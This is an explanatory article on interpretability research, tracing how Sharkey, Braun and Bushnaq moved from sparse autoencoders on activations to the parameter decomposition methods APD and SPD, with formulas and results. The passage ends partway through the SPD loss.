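# Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq's move from sparse autoencoders to parameter decomposition

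## What are sparse autoencoders, and what did the 2022 report find?

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Lucius Bushnaq research mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Sharkey and Braun worked at the company Conjecture; all three then worked at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation founded in 2023, and later at the interpretability company Goodfire, according to the profiles *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq* (from MATS, a training programme) and *Dan Braun* (from The Org, a directory). In 2022 Sharkey and Braun helped start a line of research that breaks a network's activations into simpler pieces. By 2025 they and Bushnaq were arguing that researchers should break up the network's parameters instead.

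### Features and superposition

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers set during training that stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers the layers compute for a particular input. The activations at a layer form a vector, so 256 activations define a point in a 256-dimensional space. In a transformer, the usual design for a language model, the layers read from and write to a shared vector called the residual stream. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately.

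The simplest way to read an activation vector is one entry, or neuron, at a time. This works for some neurons in vision networks, which respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve. But many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. We can infer little about what the network is doing from the fact that this neuron is active.

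Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), a group based mainly at the AI company Anthropic, had proposed an explanation a year earlier in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They start from the idea that a network represents features, which are properties of the input such as a word's gender or the presence of a dog's snout, as directions in activation space, though they admit that "feature" is hard to define satisfactorily. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but a network can represent more than *n* features if it lets their directions overlap. This is called superposition. It causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in the features whose directions overlap with it. If features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any input, interference is rare and superposition can be worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny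 network to store five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when the features were often active, but stored more, at overlapping angles, when they were sparse.

On this account a neuron is polysemantic because many feature directions have some component along its axis. Standard tools such as principal component analysis (PCA) cannot separate these features, since they find at most *n* directions in an *n*-dimensional space. Even if all the directions were known, working out how active each feature is would involve more unknowns than equations. Robert Huben (2023), in *Explaining Taking Features Out of Superposition with Sparse Autoencoders*, uses a small example to show why sparsity helps. If three features lie in a plane and only one is active at a time, always with a positive strength, then every activation vector lies on one of three rays, and the ray identifies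 the feature.

Finding a direction in the activations doesn't show that the network uses it. Researchers usually test this by ablation, which means removing or shrinking the direction and seeing whether the output changes.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a network with a single hidden layer, which researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. It approximates each activation vector $x$ by combining a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

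The encoder comes first. It multiplies $x$ by a matrix $W$, adds a bias $b$, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

The result $c$ is usually longer than $x$. Each of its entries belongs to one latent, and gives how strongly that latent is active. The decoder then multiplies $c$ by the dictionary $D$, a matrix with one column per latent:

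$$\hat{x} = Dc$$

Each column is a direction in activation space, so the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of the directions whose latents are active. Training adjusts $W$, $b$ and $D$ to make the following loss small:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha \|c\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations times a coefficient $\alpha$. It pushes most of the activations to zero. The columns of $D$ must have length one. Otherwise, as Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), training could reduce the penalty by making the columns longer and the activations smaller, without making the activations any sparser.

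Neither term measures whether the dictionary matches the network's real features. An autoencoder could in principle score well on both terms with a dictionary unrelated to those features. The aim of the 2022 report was to test whether this happens.

### The toy experiment

Researchers can only know whether a method has found the true features by testing it on data they built from known features. In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Beren Millidge, all then at Conjecture, did this with artificial "activations" in their interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*.

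They represented 512 features as random vectors of length one in a 256-dimensional space, so there were twice as many features as dimensions. Each data point combined about five features, each multiplied by a random strength between zero and one and then added together. To make the data more like a real network's, they made some features appear far more often than others and made some tend to appear together. According to Huben, the dataset had about 15 million vectors.

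For a score they used mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For each true feature $f_i$, MMCS takes the most similar column $d_j$ in the learned dictionary, and then averages over all $h$ true features:

$$\mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{h} \sum_{i=1}^{h} \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j)$$

A score of 1 means that every true feature has an exact match somewhere in the dictionary, in whatever order.

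The method worked, which mildly surprised the authors. With a dictionary of the right size, it recovered the features well for L1 coefficients from about 0.03 to about 0.3. Recovery was also nearly complete for dictionaries from one to eight times the true size, declining only slowly over that range. A low reconstruction error did not show that the autoencoder had found the right features, because with too small an L1 penalty it rebuilt the data accurately from the wrong directions.

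Larger dictionaries seemed to need larger L1 coefficients, which showed up as a diagonal line across the plots. Charlie Steiner, commenting under the post, could see no reason for this and asked whether the team was scaling the loss by the number of dimensions. The pattern arose because they were averaging the L1 penalty over the latents, so doubling the dictionary size halved the weight of the penalty on each latent. Sharkey later called this choice "pretty silly", since it had made good settings harder to find.

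The toy data were also easy for the method because they had only two features per dimension, which is mild superposition. When other readers objected that real networks probably have much more interference, Sharkey agreed that this could explain much of what went wrong in the second half of the report.

### The language model

For that half, the authors trained their own six-layer transformer on Wikipedia text, then fitted sparse autoencoders to its MLP activations. The transformer had 31 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They didn't know its true features, so they couldn't use MMCS to compare the learned features with them. They needed other signs that a dictionary was the right size and the penalty the right strength, and had worked out three on the toy data.

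The first was dead latents (the report calls them dead neurons), which never activate on any input. In the toy data, these appeared only when the dictionary was too large or the penalty too high. The second was what the report calls "loss stickiness", where both parts of the loss stayed roughly flat as the penalty rose through the range that recovered the true features. The third was agreement between dictionaries. The researchers reasoned that a dictionary of the right size should agree closely with larger ones, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one.

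Huben doubted their interpretation of this last test even on the toy data. Agreement in their plot was highest for a dictionary half the true size, and he conjectured that a small dictionary learns the most common true features rather than blends of several. If so, agreement between dictionaries would show that the features were real, but not that the dictionaries had found all of them.

On the language model, the three signs did not match the toy results. No dead latents appeared in the layer the report shows, even in the largest dictionaries. The loss fell sharply at around 1,000 latents and had a flat region near 32,000, with no clear peak to mark the right size. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions. The researchers concluded that they could not tell whether they had found the model's features. The autoencoders may have been too small or trained too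 briefly, real activations may be noisy, or a real feature may be a spread of directions instead of a single one.

If the absence of dead latents meant that even the largest dictionary was too small, the 256-dimensional model had over 100,000 features, or about 400 per dimension. The authors called the evidence "very weak" but worried about the cost it implied. They had already trained autoencoders many times larger than the MLPs they were studying. At that ratio, taking apart a frontier model might cost more than training it, and they wondered whether it would be better to build models without superposition. Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because he thought many people had read too much into it despite the caveats.

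### The 2023 update and replication

*Minor sparse coding update*, a set of slides that the same three authors posted in April 2023, used a smaller language model, with a residual stream of only 16 dimensions, and new toy data with eight features per dimension instead of two. This time the plots for the toy data and the language model looked much more alike, and the authors suspected that they had undertrained the earlier autoencoders. They estimated that the layer they studied, which had 64 MLP neurons, contained between 512 and 1,024 features, and that about 600 were easy to label. One latent responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another to Greek letters. But several latents in the slides' random sample are labelled "polysemantic", and one responds both to abbreviations for "equations" and to fragments of words about the brain.

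Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs independently reproduced the core results in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023), using a transformer with a 32-dimensional residual stream. When they stopped dividing the penalty by the dictionary size, the diagonal lines disappeared.

Cunningham and Riggs also examined the individual similarity scores that MMCS averages. When they compared dictionaries of different sizes, the scores formed two groups. Some latents had a near-identical match in the larger dictionary, while the rest matched it about as well as random vectors would. Larger dictionaries contained more of the first kind and many more of the second. This is stronger evidence than the original post had that some directions are stable, but it doesn't show what the other latents are. The replication was inconclusive about undertraining. Longer training improved the match, but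 so slowly that they could not say whether the dictionaries would ever fully converge.

### From toy data to a standard tool

Two larger studies followed in the autumn of 2023. Sharkey supervised the first, by Cunningham and colleagues, which applied sparse autoencoders to two small public language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To judge many latents, they had GPT-4 describe what activates each one, then had GPT-3.5 use that description to predict the latent's activations on other text. Each latent's score was the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. In the early layers of the residual stream, latents scored much higher than individual neurons, random directions and PCA, but the advantage shrank with depth and was minimal in the last layer. Scores also varied between latents, ranging from −0.11 to 0.57 among the first five in one dictionary.

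Ablation gave more direct evidence that the model used what the autoencoder had found. One latent responded to certain apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as one would expect if the model used that direction to complete words like "let's". Training also took far less compute than the 2022 report had warned it might, with one run taking under an hour on a single graphics processor. But the dictionaries lost information. Replacing one layer's activations with their reconstruction raised the small model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40. Accuracy and sparsity also traded off smoothly as the L1 coefficient varied, with no kink to suggest a natural setting. The researchers took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations.

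In a parallel study at Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer. They focused on a dictionary that split 512 neurons into 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic. The group had also tried building models without superposition, an alternative that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had found attractive, but gave it up. Even when only one neuron could be active at a time, neurons stayed polysemantic, because a neuron that covers two things can lower the training loss more than a neuron that covers one.

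In a retrospective written after both papers were out, Sharkey guessed that the 2022 post had sped up this research by 0.1 to 4 months. In January 2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* described the method as a popular tool in the field and listed the 2022 report among its origins. Sharkey had expected as much in his retrospective, but he wrote there that the latents were probably too fine-grained and might not match the units in which the network computes.

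## Why did the authors decide to decompose parameters instead of activations?

In his retrospective, a comment under *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey listed four faults, including the possible mismatch between latents and the network's own units. He probably wrote it in the winter of 2023–24, since it discusses papers from autumn 2023 and the forum LessWrong published the results of its review of 2022 posts in February 2024.

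A dictionary also doesn't describe how the network computes one latent from another, so researchers still have to work that out. The autoencoders of 2023 worked poorly on attention heads, which, like neurons, can do several unrelated jobs. And the L1 penalty makes the latents' activations too small.

A reader replied with an example of this shrinkage. Suppose an autoencoder with one latent has to reproduce the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus the size of its answer, $(2-x)^2 + x$. The loss is lowest at $x = 1.5$, so even a perfectly trained autoencoder outputs 1.5 instead of 2.

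Shrinkage was the easiest fault to fix. TopK autoencoders, for example, keep only a fixed number of the largest latents, so they need no L1 penalty. But changing or removing the penalty doesn't show how the network uses its activations.

### End-to-end sparse autoencoders

Braun and Sharkey first tried to fix sparse autoencoders. Training rewards a standard autoencoder for reproducing any direction in which activations vary a lot, even if later layers don't use it. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), Braun, Taylor and colleagues instead trained autoencoders to preserve the model's output, while keeping the model itself fixed. They replaced the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, ran the rest of the model, and compared the new prediction with the original.

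They compared predictions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A language model's output gives a probability for each possible next token. If two versions of the model give token $i$ the probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$, the KL divergence between them is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical. Writing $y$ for the original output, $\hat{y}$ for the output with the autoencoder inserted, and $c$ for the latents' activations, the loss is

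$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \|c\|_1$$

where $\phi$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. This leaves a loophole, because the altered activations could produce the right prediction by a route through the later layers that the original model doesn't use. The team therefore trained a second version, which also had to match the original activations $a^{(k)}$ at each later layer. For an autoencoder at layer $l$ of a network with $N$ layers, this adds the term

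$$\frac{\beta}{N-l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{N-1} \|\hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)}\|_2^2$$

The main experiments used the residual stream of GPT2-small, with dictionaries of 46,080 latents. The team also experimented on a one-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The standard autoencoders needed more than twice as many active latents for the same performance. The table compares three autoencoders at layer 6 of GPT2-small that raised the model's prediction loss by similar amounts.

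| What the autoencoder had to match | Active latents per token | Latents in use overall | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at its own layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The new latents scored at least as well on automated tests of interpretability, but training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. The standard autoencoder barely improved when Braun and colleagues gave it a larger dictionary or twice the data, so extra compute doesn't explain the new method's gains.

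As the team had feared, the output-only version's activations at later layers were far from the original model's, and two runs with different random seeds learned quite different latents. A reader of Apollo Research's summary of the paper checked which tokens activated the latents and found that these differed between runs too. The version that also matched later activations avoided both problems, but it was still a dictionary for one layer's activations. Researchers still had to choose its size and work out how the weights turn one layer's latents into the next layer's.

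### No right size for a dictionary

Dictionary size matters because larger dictionaries tend to replace one broad latent with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. The 2022 report had assumed there was a right size to find. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), including Sharkey, tested this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They asked whether any dictionary size gives a "canonical" set of units, meaning unique, complete, and made of parts that don't divide further.

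To test completeness, they moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured the effect on reconstruction. If adding a latent helped, the smaller dictionary had missed something. In one pair of dictionaries for GPT2-small, 657 of the larger one's 1,536 latents had no close match among the smaller one's 768. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure".

To test whether latents can be divided further, they trained a second autoencoder on the first one's 49,152 dictionary directions. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. When they gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's parts, it picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out much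 of each latent, but they do show that many latents in a large dictionary are combinations.

The sparsity penalty used to train sparse autoencoders helps explain why Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq decided to decompose parameters instead. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, one for each colour and shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can use nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. The penalty favours the larger dictionary even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

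Bushnaq and Bilal Chughtai, also at Apollo, argued in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (2025) that adjusting the penalty probably won't solve this. Colour and shape are the model's features because later layers read them separately, but one layer's activations don't show what later layers read.

Another of their examples is a layer of ten neurons that approximates $x^2$. The next layer uses only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, the weighted sum of neurons that gives $x^2$. The other nine dimensions are by-products of the calculation, but nothing about training an autoencoder on the ten activations favors the direction that matters. With a single circuit, a researcher could easily read that direction off the next layer's weights, but a real layer may run thousands of such circuits on overlapping sets of neurons. Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest three ways to get the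 missing information: guess the form of the model's computations in advance, use activations or gradients from several layers, or use the weights.

Researchers outside Apollo also recognised many of these problems. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. They criticise sparse autoencoders and related methods for the first step, which they group together as sparse dictionary learning. They object that reconstructions lose too much of the model's performance, that sparsity may be a poor stand-in for interpretability, and that the methods leave the geometric relations between latents unexplained. They also point out that these methods break up activations rather than the mechanisms that produce them.

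Sharkey and colleagues from more than a dozen organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025. It includes a notice that its views are not necessarily those of each author. The paper is good evidence that the problems were widely known, but not that all these researchers wanted to decompose parameters.

### The case for parameters

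In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) chose to decompose the network's weights. Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), treats all the weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of parameter components. Each component should capture one mechanism. For example, if one mechanism stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing its component should change the output on inputs where the network uses that fact, and on no others.

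Sharkey, Braun and Bushnaq looked for mechanisms in the parameters because training changes the weights, so whatever algorithm a network learns must end up in them. The full parameter vector does everything the network does and a vector of zeros does nothing, so a vector in between might do part of what the network does. A parameter vector can also span many neurons, attention heads and layers. These are good reasons to think that parameter space could contain mechanisms, but they don't show that real networks divide into them. In a footnote to *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) grant that readers must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

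There are many ways to split a network's weights into a sum of components. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues look for components that add up to the original weights and are each as simple as possible, chosen so that the network needs as few of them as possible on any input. They argue that this would solve several problems.

One reason is that training a sparse autoencoder makes the latents sparse but not the connections between them, and a larger dictionary has more connections to explain. Transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders, partly address this. They predict a layer's output from its input, so their latents describe what the layer does. But a transcoder uses a different kind of function from the layer's own, which leaves some error however many latents it has. It may also reach similar outputs by computations that the original layer couldn't perform.

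A parameter component is a piece of the original network and already describes how one set of activations turns into another. However, after applying a later version of the method to a language model, Bushnaq and colleagues wrote that they could trace which components influenced which but had not yet explained the functions connecting them. Sharkey's complaint about missing interactions therefore still partly applies.

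Parameters might also give a better definition of "feature". Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a feature is a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. "Cat or car" then counts as a feature only if the network has a mechanism for that combination, whereas it would always count if a feature were any function of the input. The definition also doesn't rely on people to judge what is interpretable, so it can include concepts they don't yet have. But it makes "feature" only as clear as "mechanism", and what counts as a mechanism depends on how the method measures simplicity. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues still lacked a principled general measure of simplicity.

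The same idea might explain the geometry of latents. The Einstein latent points partly in the same direction as latents for physics, and the APD team think this is because the network applies the same physics-related mechanisms to all of them. This is plausible, but they didn't test it experimentally in their paper.

Their last argument is that the method should work on any architecture, since every neural network has parameters. Researchers have had to adapt dictionary methods separately to attention layers and to computations that spread over several layers. A component can cover any of these, which would address Sharkey's complaint about attention heads. However, APD can count a computation that spreads over several layers as more complex than the same computation in one layer. This is because it measures a component's simplicity by the rank of its weight matrices (roughly, how many independent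 directions each matrix acts on) and adds the ranks up layer by layer. As of January 2025, the team had tested the method only on toy models.

### Feature splitting and the lookup table

Their most precise argument concerns feature splitting. Suppose a layer only multiplies its input by a $d \times d$ matrix $M$, and the inputs point in all directions. Adding latents can always improve a transcoder for this layer.

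For example, suppose $d = 2$, $M$ rotates every vector by 90 degrees, and the transcoder keeps only its most active latent. If $K$ latents are evenly spaced around the circle, every input is within $180/K$ degrees of one of them, and the largest error is $\sin(180°/K)$ times the input's length. That is 38% of the input's length with 8 latents and 3% with 100. Adding latents keeps making the transcoder more accurate with only one active at a time, but reaching 3% error takes 100 latents to describe a single rotation.

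$M$ itself can't be split into $K$ components, one for each arc of the circle, so that each input needs only one. Each component $P_i$ would have to match $M$ on its own arc. Each arc contains inputs that point in different directions, and in two dimensions a linear map's effect on two such inputs determines the whole map. So every $P_i$ would equal $M$, and the components would sum to $KM$ instead of $M$.

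The same reasoning works in $d$ dimensions, as long as the inputs that use each component span the whole space. Splitting $M$ into $d$ simpler pieces that do sum to $M$ doesn't help either, because a typical input needs all of them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the best solution is a single $d$-dimensional component, and that adding more components can't improve it.

But this argument has a gap. Add one more component, equal to $-(K-1)M$, and declare that no input needs it. The components now sum to $M$, and each input still needs only one of them. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more general version of this trick. For every training input $x$, make up a simple component $\theta_x$ that gives the right output on $x$, and mark it as needed on that input alone. Then add a leftover component, which no input needs:

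$$\theta_{\text{rest}} = \theta - \sum_x \theta_x$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's original parameter vector. This decomposition sums to the original weights, reproduces the output on every training input, and uses one component at a time. But it is only a lookup table of the training data, so it shows nothing about how the network works and fails on new inputs.

To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues require that the output stay the same when researchers remove the unneeded components in any combination, wholly or partly, not just all together. In the rotation example, an input that needs only $P_1$ should give the same output with or without $P_2$. But $P_1 + P_2 = 2M$, which doubles the output, so the decomposition fails the test. Two components that cancel each other out also both count as needed under this rule, because removing only one changes the output.

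The rule also lets researchers combine explanations of single inputs. If one set of components is enough for one input and another set is enough for a second, the two sets together must be enough for both. Researchers could then start from single inputs and build up an account of broader behaviour.

It is less clear how strictly to apply the rule. A search for the most damaging combination of removals may find one where slight interference from many unneeded components adds up and changes the output, even though the decomposition looks right. Bushnaq and colleagues have no full answer, but they suggest requiring robustness to the removals that researchers are likely to make in practice. The thought experiment therefore can't show whether parameter components avoid splitting in a real model, which the team later measured directly.

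### Replies in defence of activations

Bart Bussmann, who co-led the paper on canonical units, went on to improve autoencoders, though he later joined the parameter decomposition work. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) treats feature splitting as a problem with the training objective. It also addresses feature absorption, where a general latent fails to activate on some inputs it should cover. In a small model trained on children's stories, for example, a latent for female words stopped responding to "Lily" once a larger dictionary had a separate latent for that name.

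A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. The first few latents must reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on. If $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, training minimises the total error over the chosen sizes $\mathcal{M}$:

$$\sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2$$

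The early latents have to cover broad concepts without the later ones, so they can't omit "Lily" and rely on a more specific latent to represent it. On toy data with a known hierarchy of features, a standard autoencoder's general latents didn't fire when a more specific feature was active, while the Matryoshka version recovered the general features. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka version reduced absorption and was better at detecting and erasing chosen concepts, though its reconstruction was slightly less accurate. Its performance often held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs got worse. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that "simple changes in the training procedure" can ease problems that had looked fundamental.

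This addresses the practical problem of feature splitting well, but it is a weaker answer to Chughtai and Bushnaq's criticism. A Matryoshka autoencoder still learns only from one layer's activations, and its bias towards broad latents is based on a guess about how the model organises its features. Nesting also doesn't guarantee that separate training runs will find the same latents, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

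Other researchers defend autoencoders as tools for discovery. A position paper cited in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) is titled *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns*. For this purpose, a latent only needs to lead researchers to something they hadn't thought to look for, which they can then test in other ways, even if the latent isn't one of the network's own units. Leask and colleagues also thought autoencoders could remain useful without canonical units, and advised researchers to choose the dictionary size that suits their task. None of the arguments for decomposing parameters counts against using autoencoders for discovery.

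A commenter under *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* objected that you can't tell from the weights alone whether a model is safe. Even if you knew every weight of a classifier that separates A from B, you would still need to know what A and B are. This would be a serious problem for a method that used only the weights, but parameter decomposition also runs data through the network to find which components each input needs. Researchers can then look at the inputs that need a component to see what it is for.

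## How do the two 2025 methods decompose a network's parameters?

Both methods start from random parameter components and train them to meet three aims, which Braun and colleagues set out with APD in January 2025. In June, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) kept the aims but replaced most of the techniques used to meet them.

### Three aims

Faithfulness means that the components add up to the network's original parameters. Minimality means that the network needs as few components as possible on any one input. Simplicity means that each component's weight matrices have a low total rank.

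The simplest non-zero matrix has rank one. It is the product $uv^\top$ of a column vector and a row vector, and it turns an input $a$ into $u(v \cdot a)$, which is $u$ scaled by how far $a$ points along $v$.

Each aim rules out a useless decomposition. A single component equal to the whole network is faithful, and every input needs only one component, but it isn't simple. Treating every individual weight as a component is faithful and simple, but most inputs would need a huge number of them. Without faithfulness, the components could reproduce the network's outputs through computations that the network doesn't perform.

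Braun and colleagues derive the aims from the minimum description length principle, which says that the best description of some data is the shortest. They want to describe what the network does on each input in as few bits as possible. With $C$ components, it takes $\log_2 C$ bits to say which one is active. If it takes another $\alpha$ bits to record the contribution of each rank-one part, the description of one input costs

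$$\sum_{c\ \text{active}} \Big( \log_2 C + \alpha \sum_l \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l}) \Big)$$

where $P_{c,l}$ is component $c$'s matrix in layer $l$. This gives a rule for when to merge two rank-one pieces. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so that naming one takes 10 bits, and $\alpha$ is 8. On an input that needs both pieces, describing them separately costs 36 bits, while a merged component costs 26. On an input that needs only one piece, the separate description costs 18 bits and the merged one still costs 26. Merging therefore pays if the pieces are active together on more than about 44% of the inputs that use either. A larger $\alpha$ raises this threshold, so the "right" decomposition depends partly on a number that researchers choose.

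### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues' small network shows what the aims pick out. Its input $x$ is a list of five features, most of them zero. The network squeezes them into two dimensions and then tries to rebuild them:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has two rows and five columns. Column $w_c$ is the direction that represents feature $c$, and after training the five directions point to the corners of a pentagon. If $e_c$ is a vector with a 1 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere, then

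$$W = w_1e_1^\top + w_2e_2^\top + w_3e_3^\top + w_4e_4^\top + w_5e_5^\top$$

Each of these rank-one matrices is a copy of $W$ with every column but one set to zero. Suppose only feature 1 is active, with strength 0.8. Then $Wx = 0.8w_1$, and $w_1e_1^\top$ alone gives this result because the other four matrices only multiply zeros. When $W^\top$ maps the two dimensions back to five, the bias and the ReLU remove most of the interference between features. Braun and colleagues therefore treat the five matrices as the network's true mechanisms.

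Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, can't recover the columns of $W$. It gives at most as many pieces as the matrix's rank, which is at most two because $W$ has two rows. Each of the two pieces would blend several features, and a typical input would need both. Splitting $W$ by column gives more pieces in total, but an input with any active features needs only about 1.1 of them on average, because each feature is active 5% of the time in the training data.

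### APD

APD gives each component as many numbers as the whole network. To find out which components matter for an input, it runs the network forwards and then backwards to get the gradient, which says how much each output would change if each parameter changed slightly. The dot product of the gradient with a component $P_c$ estimates how much the output would change if researchers removed that component. APD combines these estimates over the network's $d$ outputs $f_o$ into an attribution:

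$$A_c(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d} \big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x) \cdot P_c\big)^2}$$

APD then adds up only the $k$ components with the largest attributions and runs the input through the network again with these parameters. Training adjusts the chosen components so that this second output matches the original. In the experiments, APD chose components across a batch of inputs, so $k$ was an average per input and didn't have to be a whole number.

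The full loss has a term for each aim:

$$\Big\|\theta - \sum_c P_c\Big\|^2 + \beta\, D\Big(f(x,\theta),\, f\big(x, \textstyle\sum_{\text{top } k} P_c\big)\Big) + \alpha \sum_{\text{top } k} \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

Here $\theta$ is the original parameter vector and $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs. The last term uses the singular values $\lambda$, which give the strength of each independent direction in a matrix. A matrix's rank is its number of nonzero singular values. Gradient descent can't minimise a count, so APD uses the Schatten norm, which raises each singular value to a power $p$ between 0 and 1 and adds up the results. With $p = 0.5$, singular values of 1 and 0 give a penalty of 1, while two values of 0.5 give 1.41, so the penalty favours lower rank.

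On the five-feature network, APD recovered the columns' directions almost exactly, but it was very brittle. Braun and colleagues had more success with a larger network that stores 40 features in 10 dimensions. In both networks the components were too small, with columns that were on average 0.893 times the true length in the small network and 0.935 times in the larger one. The team suspected a conflict between reproducing the output and keeping the Schatten norm low, since shrinking a component lowers the penalty even if its direction is already correct. If one component is too small, others have to make up the difference for the sum to stay faithful.

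Choosing $k$ caused more trouble. In Daniel Filan's interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Sharkey explained that the team searched for values that gave the known answer, which is impossible for a network nobody understands yet. Even on toy models, no value was quite right. One model had 100 features, each active 1% of the time, so inputs had one active feature on average. When the team set $k$ to 1, some components handled two features, and when they raised it to 1.28, some features were spread across several components.

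APD also needed a lot of memory. If the number of components grows with the number of parameters $N$, storing them takes on the order of $N^2$ numbers in the worst case. Gradients can also poorly predict the effect of removing a component altogether. Sharkey's example is an attention head that puts almost all its attention on one word. Small changes to its weights barely alter the output, so the attribution is low, but removing the weights could alter the output a lot.

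### SPD

SPD splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top$$

The number of subcomponents $C$ can be larger than the matrix's rank, so SPD can find five subcomponents in a matrix with two rows. Rank-one subcomponents also take little memory to store. For a 1,000-by-50 matrix, each takes 1,050 numbers instead of 50,000.

In place of attributions and a fixed $k$, SPD predicts a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. A very small neural network makes each prediction from a single number, $v_c \cdot a$, which is how far the layer's input activations $a$ point along the direction that the subcomponent reads. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask:

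$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\, r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The mask can therefore fall anywhere between $g_c$ and 1. Training pushes the masked network to give the same output as the original, so a prediction of $g$ amounts to a claim about how much of the subcomponent researchers can remove.

| Causal importance | Range of the mask | What should leave the output unchanged |
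|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | Removing all of the subcomponent, any part of it, or nothing |
| 0.95 | 0.95 to 1 | Removing up to 5% of it |
| 1 | Always 1 | Only keeping it whole |

In the five-feature network, when only feature 1 is active, the correct importances are 1 for $w_1e_1^\top$ and 0 for the rest. If SPD predicted 0 for $w_1e_1^\top$, the masks would randomly vary the feature's strength and make the output wrong, so training would raise the prediction. If SPD split $W$ into the two SVD pieces, both would usually need an importance of 1, so the total importance would be 2 instead of 1.

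Random masks also approximately enforce the rule against lookup tables, which requires the output to be preserved when any combination of the unneeded parts is removed. There are infinitely many combinations, so SPD samples one at each training step. Sampling can miss damaging combinations that are rare enough, and the 2026 method, VPD, deliberately searches for them.

The SPD loss has four terms:

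$$L_{\text{faithfulness}} + \beta_1 L_{\text{all layers}} + \beta_2 L_{\text{one layer}} + \beta_3 \sum_{l,c} |g_c^l(x)|^p$$

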